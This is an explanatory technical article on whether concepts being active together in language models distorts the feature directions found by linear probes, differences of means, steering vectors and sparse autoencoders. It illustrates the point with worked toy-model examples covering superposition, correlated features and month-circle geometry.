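# Whether concept co-activation in large language models disrupts feature-direction methods

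## What are feature directions, and how can concepts be active together?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Interpretability researchers study what the network represents as it makes each prediction. Much of their work treats each concept, such as past tense or the city of Paris, as its own direction in a space of numbers inside the model. Researchers find these directions with methods such as linear probes, differences of means and sparse autoencoders. They can then use a direction to check whether the concept is present in a given text, or to push the model towards the concept, which is called steering.

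Concepts are seldom active alone. A single word can be a preposition, a term of place and the start of a phrase, and the model represents all of this in one set of numbers. Co-activation means that two or more features are present in the same set of numbers. In small artificial networks, where experimenters know the true directions, some patterns of co-activation cause feature-direction methods to find the wrong ones. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a language model, so it is much harder to tell whether the same thing happens there.

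### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each revision is an addition:

h (after the layer) = h (before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

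Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector h for one token at one layer is called an activation.

If each word in "The cat was sleeping under the table" is one token, the model has seven activations at each layer. The activation at "under" initially represents little more than the word itself. Some layers later, it may also contain information that attention has copied from "cat" or "sleeping". It cannot contain information from "table", because attention in a model that predicts the next token cannot use later tokens. At most, it contains a prediction that some object will follow.

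The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about what such a vector is made of:

h ≈ Σ zᵢvᵢ

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature in this activation, which is zero for most features most of the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stated the hypothesis in the form most researchers now use. They added that only the step from features to activation is linear. The features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text. For example, no simple sum over letters or words would pick out the prepositions in a page of English.

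The linear representation hypothesis holds, at least roughly, for many concepts. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list sentiment, plurality, truthfulness and the latitude and longitude of places among the concepts for which experimenters have found linear representations. They also list exceptions. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024), and several other models arrange numbers in a spiral when they add.

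These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that version almost certainly false for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. Barez and colleagues largely agree, describing the hypothesis as "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

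The weak version, that some features are directions, has a different problem. It can't be refuted, because any counterexample can be counted as one of the features that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. A small model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes for black against white stones in its activations were only 62 to 75 percent accurate. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 percent, because the model represented the board linearly relative to the player whose move it was.

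### Superposition and interference

A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), if any two unit vectors may overlap slightly, with an inner product of up to some small ε, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with n.

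Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks exploit this. They trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more of them, with overlapping directions. That large language models do the same is still a hypothesis. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

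The price of overlap appears when one tries to read a single feature. Let bᵢ be a vector meant for reading feature i. Its inner product with the activation is

bᵢ·h = (bᵢ·vᵢ)zᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (bᵢ·vⱼ)zⱼ + remainder

The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, which is the amount that all the other active features add to the reading, and the remainder covers whatever in the activation the features leave out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the reading this way and works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = z₁ − z₂. If only feature 1 is on, h is 1, and if only feature 2 is on, h is −1, so the sign of h shows which feature is on. If both are on, h is 0, the same as when neither is, and no method can distinguish these two cases. If each feature is active independently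 on one token in a hundred, both are active on one token in ten thousand.

In this example, overlap causes errors only when both features are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give a formula for this interaction between pairs of directions that a sparse autoencoder has found. A pair's average interaction is the overlap of the two directions, times the frequency with which both are active, times the average product of their strengths when they are. The interaction is therefore zero if the two are never active together. Overlap can still cause false readings in that case, because an active feature adds to the reading of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own, even if that other feature is off. For example, no token is both a preposition and a closing bracket in Python code, but if the directions for the two nearly coincided,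 every such bracket would be misread as a preposition. A threshold can filter out a small false reading, but not one as large as a true reading.

### Four methods

A linear probe is fitted to labelled examples. For example, a researcher collects activations at five thousand prepositions and five thousand other words, then fits a vector w and a constant c so that w·h + c is positive for the prepositions and negative for the rest. The vector w is the probe's direction, and it can differ from the feature direction even when the probe is perfect. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with the concepts "cat" and "happy". Suppose the feature direction v is (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". The probe direction (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", but it is about 37 degrees away from the feature direction for "cat".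 A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Establishing that requires an intervention.

A difference of means needs no fitting. One averages the activations with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a contrast between a concept and its opposite, such as positive and negative sentiment, from a contrast between a concept and its mere absence. What comes out depends on the company the concept keeps. If activations are sums of features that are simply on or off, then the difference for feature i is

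δᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ [P(j given i) − P(j given not i)] vⱼ

where P(j given i) is the share of tokens with feature j among those that have feature i. Every other feature that is more common in one group than in the other leaves a piece of its own direction in the result. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives the everyday form of the problem: a difference of means can pick up topic, writing style or length if the examples are not balanced for them. The choice of comparison group matters as much. Average the activations at "under", subtract the average over all other words, and the result contains the direction for "preposition". Subtract the average over other prepositions instead, and that part cancels.

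Steering adds a direction v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h′ = h + βv, where β sets the strength. The vector is often a difference of means. A direction from a probe or a sparse autoencoder can be used in the same formula, but it may not be suitable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a probe is a measurement and a difference of means is a displacement, which are different kinds of mathematical object even though a computer stores both as the same sort of list. For example, adding the cat probe's direction, (1, −0.75), to an activation raises "cat" by about 1.56 but also lowers "happy" by about 0.94, so the probe is a poor steering vector even though it detects "cat" perfectly. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that factors that co-occur with the target in the examples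 can also contaminate a difference of means.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a second, small network that rebuilds the model's activations in two steps:

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The first step turns the activation into a much longer list z, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. The second step adds up the columns of D, each weighted by its entry in z, to produce ĥ. Training makes ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of z active, either by penalizing their total size or by keeping only a fixed number of the largest. Each entry of z is a latent, and its column of D is its direction. The L0 is the average number of latents active per token. For SAEs that fix this number, Barez and colleagues report common settings between 32 and 150.

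Researchers name a latent afterwards, based on the texts that activate it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and at pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers held this latent at ten times its usual maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. This is good evidence that the latent affects the model's output. In general, though, researchers have to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the model, so Shi and colleagues use "latent" and "feature" as separate terms.

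### Sharing a token and sharing a passage

Every formula above applies to the activation at a single token. This is easy to forget because people usually say two concepts occur together when they appear in the same sentence or on the same page.

In the sentence "The cat was sleeping under the table", the token "under" has several concepts of its own. It is a preposition of place, it expresses the relation "below", and it is an English word in lower case. Past tense belongs to "was" and the animal belongs to "cat", so these concepts are present at "under" only if attention has carried them there, which has to be tested by experiment. "Table" and "furniture" only share the sentence with "under". A count of words per sentence would record "cat", "under" and "table" as three concepts occurring together, even though perhaps no activation in the model contains all three until the last word.

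This distinction limits what some of the published evidence can show. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on real word co-occurrence in Wikipedia text, counting a word as active if it appeared anywhere in a block of twenty consecutive lines or paragraphs. "December" and "Christmas" are correlated in such data because articles mention them near each other, but that does not mean a language model represents both in one activation. The researchers also removed common function words and prepositions from the vocabulary, so "under" does not occur in the main data.

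The surrounding passage also affects the activations at single tokens. A feature for "this text is about pets" could be active at every word of a paragraph, even "under", and would then be co-active with any other features active at each word. How often concepts appear together in passages is a fair guide to which ones might be active at the same token, but it can't establish that they are.

### Density, correlation, implication and joint codes

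The simplest kind of co-activation is density, written k, which is the number of features active in one activation, regardless of which ones they are. If twenty features were each switched on by a separate coin toss, about ten would be active at a time, and knowing whether one was active would tell you nothing about the others. At the word "under", k is at least five if the model represents each concept a grammarian would name as a separate feature. The true value is unknown, and a sparse autoencoder's L0 can't settle it because L0 depends partly on a setting its designer chose.

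Two features are correlated if they occur together more or less often than they would by chance, that is, if P(i and j) differs from P(i) × P(j). For example, the activation at "under" may represent both "preposition" and a prediction that an article such as "the" comes next. These features often occur together, but not always, since "under the table" has an article after the preposition and "under pressure" does not. Correlation can also be negative, as it is between "preposition" and "verb", which hardly ever describe the same token. Correlation doesn't require high density. Two features that are active on only one token in a thousand, and nearly always on the same one, are strongly correlated even if few other features are active there.

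Implication is an extreme form of correlation in which feature i never occurs without feature j, so P(j given i) = 1. Every preposition of place is a preposition, but many prepositions, such as "of", usually have nothing to do with place. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 percent of tokens are prepositions and 4 percent are prepositions of place. If the two concepts were independent, they would occur together on about half a percent of tokens, but in this example they occur together on 4 percent. Implication deserves separate treatment because one of the four possible combinations never occurs, since no text can contain a preposition of place that is not a preposition.

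That gap matters for a proof in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). The paper shows that, under certain conditions, any other equally economical dictionary of directions must use at least twice as many features as the true one on some inputs. One condition is that the data cover every combination of features. Taken literally, this condition is not met by a language with prepositions of place.

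One concept can also easily seem to imply another when it does not. The word "under" does not imply place, since "under eighteen" refers to age, and the relation "below" does not imply a preposition, since the verb "underlie" can express it too. Even an implication that holds in grammar is only a reason to presume that a model's features are related in the same way. Every preposition of place is a preposition, for example, but a model might represent prepositions of place with one direction and all other prepositions with another, in which case the two features exclude each other.

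A joint code is a part of the activation that stands for a combination and is not the sum of its parts. For two features the activation would then contain

zᵢvᵢ + zⱼvⱼ + uᵢⱼ

with uᵢⱼ appearing only when both are active. There is a good reason to expect something of the sort. Compare "The cat was sleeping under the table" with "The table was standing under the cat". If the last activation of each sentence held nothing more about the arrangement than directions for "cat", "table" and "under", those parts would add up to the same vector in both, and the model could not tell which was on top. It needs something further. One might reply that the sum survives if the features are "cat as the lower thing" and "table as the upper thing", each with its own direction. That reply is legitimate, and Elhage and colleagues say outright that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts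 as the features. But a researcher who goes looking for "cat" with a probe has already made that choice, and for her the extra vector is a joint code. It does not depend on how often the two concepts meet. A rare pair can have one, and a common pair can do without.

What counts as a wrong direction depends on the method. A difference of means or a latent is wrong if it points away from vᵢ and partly along the directions of other features. The same is true of a steering vector, because adding it would then change unintended concepts. A probe can be right even if it points away from vᵢ, as the cat probe does, but it is wrong if it responds to features that happened to accompany the concept in its training examples. The question is therefore which of density, correlation, implication and joint codes make a method return a wrong direction, and which of them occur in real language models.

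## Which kinds of co-activation spoil directions in toy models?

Most of this research builds on the toy model that Elhage and colleagues built in 2022. Experimenters invent the features rather than taking them from language, decide how often each is active and which others it is active with, and train a small network to store them. They can then check the directions that any method finds against the true ones, which the network's weights contain.

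### Inputs, bottleneck, output and loss

The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get an activation with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of W is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by its strength. The network then tries to recover the input from this bottleneck with the same matrix, transposed:

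x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Entry i of Wᵀh is the inner product of h with direction i. The constants in b are learned along with W, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the average of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters give feature i. Since h is a plain sum, this model can't contain a joint code. If a method goes wrong here, the cause is density, correlation or implication.

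Elhage and colleagues show that without the ReLU, overlap never helps, and the best solution represents only as many features as there are dimensions. The loss has one term that falls as the network represents more features and another that grows with Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² for every overlapping pair. With the ReLU, some overlap causes no error. If only feature 1 is active and direction 2 points away from direction 1, the reading for feature 2 is negative, and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is correct because feature 2 is inactive. A slightly negative b lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too.

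In the experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs when each feature was inactive 80 percent of the time. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions have a cosine of −0.81. If each direction has a length of 1.2, each entry of b is −0.45, and only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the output is about 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the other four, which is correct.

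When features 1 and 3 are active together, their sum points exactly along direction 2, which lies between their directions. The output is about 0.44 for feature 2, which is inactive, and 0 for features 1 and 3, which are both active.

Sharing dimensions therefore helps only if such collisions are rare. Roe and Goldstein point out in *Alternative Models of Superposition* that with five independent features, each active on 5 percent of inputs, exactly one is active about 20 percent of the time and two or more about 2 percent of the time. If each were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81 percent of inputs. Independence matters as much as rarity, because two rare features that always activate together collide whenever either is active.

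The result also depends on the loss. Roe and Goldstein removed the ReLU and scored the network on only one target feature per input, ignoring false readings on the others. The network gave directions to 100 features in two dimensions, and in one run 31 of them produced the highest output when active alone. Commenters objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task far too easy, since a real network has to read features out with little interference. The objection seems right, but the experiment does show that the 2022 geometry depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues likewise list the encoder, the feature distribution and the loss as affecting which features end up in superposition.

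### Correlated and anti-correlated features

To study correlation, Elhage and colleagues grouped features into sets. In a correlated set, all features were active or inactive together, but their strengths varied independently. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

With two correlated pairs and two dimensions, the network put the members of each pair at right angles, so they didn't interfere with each other when both were active. With two anti-correlated pairs, it put the members of each pair in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. With three correlated pairs, there was no longer room for right angles, and the members of each pair ended up side by side in a hexagon, where they give each other positive false readings, which do less harm to a feature that is already on.

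A larger network represented two sets of ten features in only ten dimensions, with features correlated within each set but not between sets. The directions within each set were nearly at right angles, so the overlap was between uncorrelated features. This suggests that correlation can make a network separate features more cleanly. Prieto and colleagues, who took their correlations from real text, found arrangements in which overlap between correlated features helps.

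The damaging case is collapse, in which a correlated pair ends up with one shared direction. Elhage and colleagues produced it with the three pairs in two dimensions by changing only how often the features were active:

| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Result |
|---|---|
| up to about 5 percent | six separate directions |
| about 5 to 15 percent | one pair collapsed |
| about 15 to 20 percent | two pairs collapsed |
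| about 25 to 50 percent | all three pairs collapsed |
| above about 50 percent | close to principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the few directions along which data vary most. It is a good strategy for such pairs because, if a and b are both active with independent strengths between 0 and 1, their sum accounts for seven eighths of the total squared strength and their difference for one eighth. A network with limited capacity therefore loses little by storing the sum and dropping the difference.

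The correlation was perfect in every row of the table, but the density k rose from an average of 0.3 active features per input at the 5 percent mark to 1.5 at the 25 percent mark. So collapse required a strong correlation, a shortage of dimensions and enough density that superposition substantially increased the loss. After collapse, no probe or sparse autoencoder can recover a and b separately from the activation, because the network no longer encodes the difference between them.

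Elhage and colleagues thought some of the geometry was probably peculiar to the toy model. Two-dimensional networks were also hard to train, and some of the collapses they saw were optimization failures. Perfect correlation is also an extreme case. In most of the failures described in the rest of this section, the network has stored two features well, but the method mixes them up.

### What correlation does to a difference of means

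For features that are simply on or off, the earlier formula for a difference of means, with a as the target and b standing for each other feature, is

δ_a = v_a + Σ_b [P(b|a) − P(b|not a)] v_b

The bracketed term comes from the subtraction, since v_b is present in a fraction P(b|a) of the activations with a and a fraction P(b|not a) of those without a.

Suppose features a and b have unit directions v_a and v_b at right angles. If b is on in 80 percent of the examples with a and 20 percent of those without a, then δ_a = v_a + 0.6v_b, which is about 31 degrees from v_a. Steering with δ_a would add 0.6 units of b for every unit of a.

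If b is on in 90 percent of the examples with a and also in 90 percent of those without, the bracket is zero and the estimate is exactly v_a. Yet if a is on in half the examples, the two features are active together in 45 percent of all examples, compared with 40 percent before. A feature that is nearly always present does not distort a difference of means, because it is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

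Density matters in two ways. First, small correlations add up. If 25 other features, all at right angles to v_a and to each other, are each 20 percentage points more common with a than without it, their combined contribution is as long as v_a itself and tilts the estimate by 45 degrees. Second, more active features add more sampling noise. If 1,000 independent features are each active on a tenth of tokens, about 100 are on at once, and chance differences between two groups of 5,000 examples would tilt the estimate by about 11 degrees. With 50,000 examples per group, this tilt would fall to about 3 degrees, but more data would not reduce the tilt caused by correlation.

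When one concept implies another, the estimate for the narrower concept tilts more. In the invented figures from before, 12 percent of tokens are prepositions and 4 percent are prepositions of place. Every preposition of place is a preposition, but only about 8 percent of other tokens are, so the estimate for "preposition of place" contains 0.92 of the direction for "preposition" and tilts by about 43 degrees. A third of prepositions are prepositions of place, and no other tokens are, so the estimate for "preposition" contains only 0.33 of the direction for "preposition of place" and tilts by about 18 degrees.

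The correlated pairs in the 2022 model are the limiting case, because a and b are always on together. The difference of means for a is therefore identical to the one for b. Even where the network stored the two features at right angles, the method returns the same vector for both, 45 degrees from each.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same contamination in a language model. The researchers wanted a direction for reasoning, but if the model's failures are concentrated in one class of a yes-or-no task, a vector built by contrasting successes with failures will capture the direction of the label. Such a vector can just push the model towards one answer.

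### Why the best direction for reading can be the wrong one to add

A regression probe can avoid this tilt. Where a difference of means takes each average as it comes, a regression takes account of how the dimensions of the activation vary together. For a yes-or-no concept its direction is proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹δ_a

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the 80/20 example with a on half the time, each feature has a variance of 0.25 and the two have a covariance of 0.15. Multiplying δ_a = (1, 0.6) by the inverse of that matrix gives (4, 0), which points exactly along v_a.

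The probe can do this because the examples include a without b and b without a. Only errors on those examples penalize a probe for using b as a stand-in for a. If the two always occur together, Σ has no inverse, and infinitely many probes fit the labels equally well. Implication is less of a problem, because a regression on clean data can separate "preposition" from "preposition of place" as long as some prepositions are not prepositions of place, even though the fourth combination, a preposition of place that is not a preposition, never occurs.

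Regression is the better method if v_a and v_b are at right angles. If they overlap, a probe has to turn away from v_a to cancel the interference from b, as the cat probe did earlier. The table shows how far each method's direction is from v_a in four cases. "Correlated" again means 80 and 20 percent, and "overlapping" means the two unit directions have an inner product of 0.6.

| The two features | Difference of means | Regression probe |
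|---|---|---|
| uncorrelated, at right angles | 0° | 0° |
| correlated, at right angles | 31° | 0° |
| uncorrelated, overlapping | 0° | 37° |
| correlated, overlapping | 19° | 37° |

In the last row, neither method returns v_a. The probe still reads a perfectly. The difference of means has a smaller error than when v_a and v_b were at right angles, but only because v_b is now closer to v_a. Recovering v_a requires knowing about b and holding it fixed, for instance by comparing examples that have both features with examples that have only b.

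Neuroscientists encountered the difference between reading and writing before interpretability researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best way to read the brain signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the classifier gives both channels equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal. In another example, the two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier then gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

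Their remedy is to multiply the classifier's weights by the covariance of the data, which turns a direction for reading the signal into an estimate of the direction in which it was written. For a yes-or-no concept, this estimate is the difference of means, according to *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022). They tested it in image-classification networks with concepts they had inserted, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They could measure the true direction by comparing the same image with and without the timestamp. In one of the networks, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than a classifier's weights were at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, although the classifier was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

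The remedy works only if the distracting feature is unrelated to the concept. The heartbeat and the noise in Haufe and colleagues' examples meet this condition. When the feature and the concept are correlated, multiplying by the covariance brings the tilt back. In the 80/20 example, it turns the correct probe, (1, 0), into a vector along (1, 0.6), the direction of the contaminated difference of means.

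*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) argues for the difference of means in language models, again for a distracting feature that varies independently of the concept. Its experiments added directions for "true", derived from statements about cities, to activations in Meta's LLaMA-2 models to make them treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats the false statements like true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The two methods' probes were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

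Some researchers now use separate directions for tracing what happens inside the model and for measuring accuracy. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, uses the plain difference of means as the concept's direction for tracing, and applies the covariance correction only to measure accuracy. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws the same distinction. This is sensible, but a plain difference of means keeps any tilt caused by correlations in the examples.

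### Sparse autoencoders and common combinations

A sparse autoencoder's training objective has no term for a or b individually, and when the two often occur together, one latent for the pair can give a lower training loss than a separate latent for each.

Suppose the model has three features at right angles, all of strength 1 when active. Features 1 and 2 often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The sparse autoencoder has three latents, and its loss is the squared error plus 0.3 times the total size of the latents. With one latent per feature, the pair adds 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the loss each time it occurs. A single latent pointing halfway between the two features can represent the pair with a size of √2, which adds only 0.42. The other two latents then represent feature 1 alone and feature 2 alone, so none is left for feature 3. Missing feature 3 adds a net 0.7 to the loss each time it occurs.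 The combined latent therefore gives a lower total loss if the pair is more than about four times as common as feature 3.

An encoder can implement this easily. If h₁ and h₂ are the strengths of the two common features, the latents

ReLU(h₁ − h₂), ReLU(h₂ − h₁), ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

are active for feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and the pair, and exactly one of them is on in each case. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the result with colours and shapes: a latent for "red triangle" replaces the latents for "red" and "triangle". A researcher who found such a latent might well take it for a joint code, although the activation contains nothing beyond the sum of the two parts. Adding more latents need not help, since the autoencoder can spend them on the same pair in different proportions.

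In 2024, interpretability researchers tested the argument on a small network of the 2022 type, with two dimensions and four features, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. Every input had exactly one colour and one shape, and all four combinations were equally common. The network stored the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations, using five learning rates and five sparsity penalty strengths.

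When the colour and the shape always had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly learned directions off the axes. At one setting, only one of five runs found any of the four original features. When the two strengths varied independently, nearly all the autoencoders learned the four combinations cleanly. In a third version, where three quarters of the inputs had a colour or a shape but not both, more autoencoders found the original features, but not reliably at any setting. A penalty on overlapping latents, proposed as a fix, made no difference in this toy model. It could hardly have helped, because the four diagonals of a square are at right angles or opposite to one another, just as the four axis directions are.

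In the first two versions, each shape is equally common with each colour, so colour and shape are uncorrelated. A difference of means for one colour would therefore point exactly along the right axis. The sparse autoencoder still fails, because no feature ever appears alone.

Readers of the experiment replied that this was not a failure. The autoencoder receives only points in a plane, which infinitely many pairs of axes can describe, and its training data doesn't indicate which pair the experimenters intended. When the strengths are equal, all the points lie on the two diagonals, so the combinations are the natural description of the data. One of the experimenters accepted this for the equal-strength version and added that sets of mutually exclusive features were probably not the best way to study the problem.

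The objection is too strong when the strengths are independent. The points then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes, so a method that looks for statistically independent components could find those axes. The sparsity penalty still favours the diagonals. For an autoencoder with four latents and perfect reconstruction, the total size of the latents averages 1 along the axes and 0.94 along the diagonals. In the third version, which has many single features, the order reverses, with averages of about 0.63 along the axes and 0.77 along the diagonals. The autoencoders that still missed the axes in that version had failed to minimize their loss. So the objective can favour combinations, and, separately, training doesn't always reach the optimum. Using only two dimensions may make the training problem worse. Earlier experiments with many more features had found settings that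 recovered them, although averages over all features could hide poor recovery of a few strongly correlated pairs.

The best theoretical argument that sparse autoencoders can find the parts is in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Someone who had only seen trees beside sidewalks could use the single word "sidewalktree", but would need a clumsy phrase to describe the first tree they saw in a field. The paper proves that a dictionary with the right sparsity and a low enough error recovers the most common features even when it is too small to hold all of them. One condition is that for every pair of features, each occurs without the other at least some fixed share of the time. The colours and shapes meet this condition, but their four directions lie in a plane, so they aren't different enough to meet another condition, which is that the features be readable at all. The toy experiment therefore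 doesn't contradict the theorem.

Newer toy datasets make it easier to change one co-activation pattern at a time. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses up to 100 independent features, each active on 20 percent of inputs. With 100 features, about 20 are active at once, and pairs occur together only by chance. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) can add correlation without changing how often each feature is active. It draws a set of correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches a feature on if its number passes a threshold. It can also make the presence of one feature imply the presence of another.

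Implication breaks the theorem's condition on pairs, since the narrower feature never occurs without the broader one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves a weaker result for this case, and an identity shows why it has to be weaker. Let p be "preposition" and c be "preposition of place". For any positive number λ,

zₚvₚ + z_c v_c = (zₚ + λz_c)vₚ + z_c(v_c − λvₚ)

Both sides describe the same activation with two active latents, and each latent is active on the same tokens on both sides. If vₚ and v_c are at right angles and λ is 1, the second direction on the right is 45 degrees away from v_c. The two versions have the same reconstruction error and the same L0, so neither measure can be used to choose between them. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large enough dictionary finds when each feature is active, but not that it finds the feature's direction. Implied and correlated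 features also cause absorption and hedging, two faults of trained sparse autoencoders. Even without these faults, a latent can be active on every preposition of place and nothing else, and be labeled correctly, but still have the wrong direction for steering.

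## Can overlap between co-active concepts help the model?

Prieto and colleagues found that overlap can improve a network's readings, whereas the toy models described so far mostly treat it as a source of error. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, the presence of one is evidence for the other, and a network that gives them overlapping directions adds this evidence to its reading of each. They call this constructive interference. It matters for feature-direction methods because a network will not learn to keep the directions of correlated features apart if their overlap reduces its error.

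### A toy model with real word statistics

The network is the 2022 toy model, again with an m-dimensional bottleneck, but with different data. Each input x now describes one of the blocks of Wikipedia text mentioned earlier, which come from the WikiText-103 collection. The d entries of x stand for 10,000 words, and an entry is 1 if its word occurs in the block and 0 otherwise. Linguists call such a list a bag of words because it leaves out the order of the words.

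To test whether overlap helped, the researchers compared each word's output in real blocks with its output when every other entry was zero. A word on its own gets no interference, so if interference only did harm, every word would do best alone. But words about the Beatles did better in real blocks, where the network accounted for more than half of the variance in whether "Beatles" and the band members' surnames were present, compared with almost none when each word occurred alone. In 81 percent of the held-out blocks that contained "Beatles", the output was closer to the correct value with the other words than without them.

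The same related words also appear in blocks that don't mention the Beatles. In those blocks, a negative b and the ReLU remove most of the false reading. As a result, the output is too low when "Beatles" appears in an unusual context.

The explanation lies in the covariance of the words. Without the ReLU, and with b set to its best value, the network's average squared error is

tr[(WᵀW − I) Σ (WᵀW − I)]

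where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries, WᵀW contains the overlaps between directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Shi and colleagues give a more general version of this formula and stress that overlap alone does not determine the error. The covariance matters too, because it determines how the contributions from different features combine.

The W with the lowest error keeps the m directions in which the inputs vary most, as principal component analysis does. If all features were independent and equally variable, this would lose a share (d − m)/d of the variance. But a text's topic, such as chemistry, makes many words more likely at once, so a relatively small number of directions contains much of the variance. This means the covariance matrix is approximately low-rank.

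Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of all squared weights, favours this solution. In the best linear solution, WᵀW is a projection onto m dimensions, so the squared lengths of the d feature directions add up to m. If every direction had length 1, they would add up to d. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is 200 for the linear solution and 10,000 for directions of length 1. The average squared length in the linear solution is therefore only 0.02, which is also the average amount that a word adds to its own output. Nearly all of the rest of that output has to come from other words.

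### Twelve months in two dimensions

An artificial dataset with 12 features makes the mechanism easy to check. The features stand for the months. For each input, a program picks a month, blurs it slightly into a point on a circular calendar, and switches each feature on with probability

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5 cos θ − 2))

where θ is the angle between that feature's month and the chosen point. At these settings, about 4.3 of the 12 features are on at once, so the data are dense as well as correlated. Any given month is on in 36 percent of inputs. If January is on, February is on 71 percent of the time and July only 1.5 percent.

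When the bottleneck had two dimensions, the network placed the 12 directions in a circle, in calendar order, so neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.87. In the best linear solution, which has the same geometry, each direction has a squared length of 1/6 and each entry of b is 0.36. If November to March are on, every active month has a higher output than every inactive one. The outputs are 0.98 for January, 0.90 for December and February, and 0.67 for November and March, compared with 0.36 for October and April and 0.05 or less for the other months.

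If only January is on, its output is just 0.52, and December and February, which are off, have outputs of 0.50. The circle works because neighbouring months usually occur together, and it would work poorly for independent features. January and July point in opposite directions, so if only those two are on, they cancel and leave the same activation as when no month is on.

From about six dimensions, the network switched to a different arrangement, with opposite months such as January and July at the two ends of a shared axis. The 2022 model stored anti-correlated features in the same way, and the ReLU removes nearly all the interference. At 12 dimensions, each month had a direction at right angles to all the others. A calculation of the share of variance that each arrangement captures makes the timing of the switch plausible:

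| Dimensions | Best linear solution | Opposed pairs with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 percent | 33 percent |
| 3 | 71 percent | 49 percent |
| 4 | 77 percent | 65 percent |
| 5 | 80 percent | 81 percent |
| 6 | 83 percent | 98 percent |

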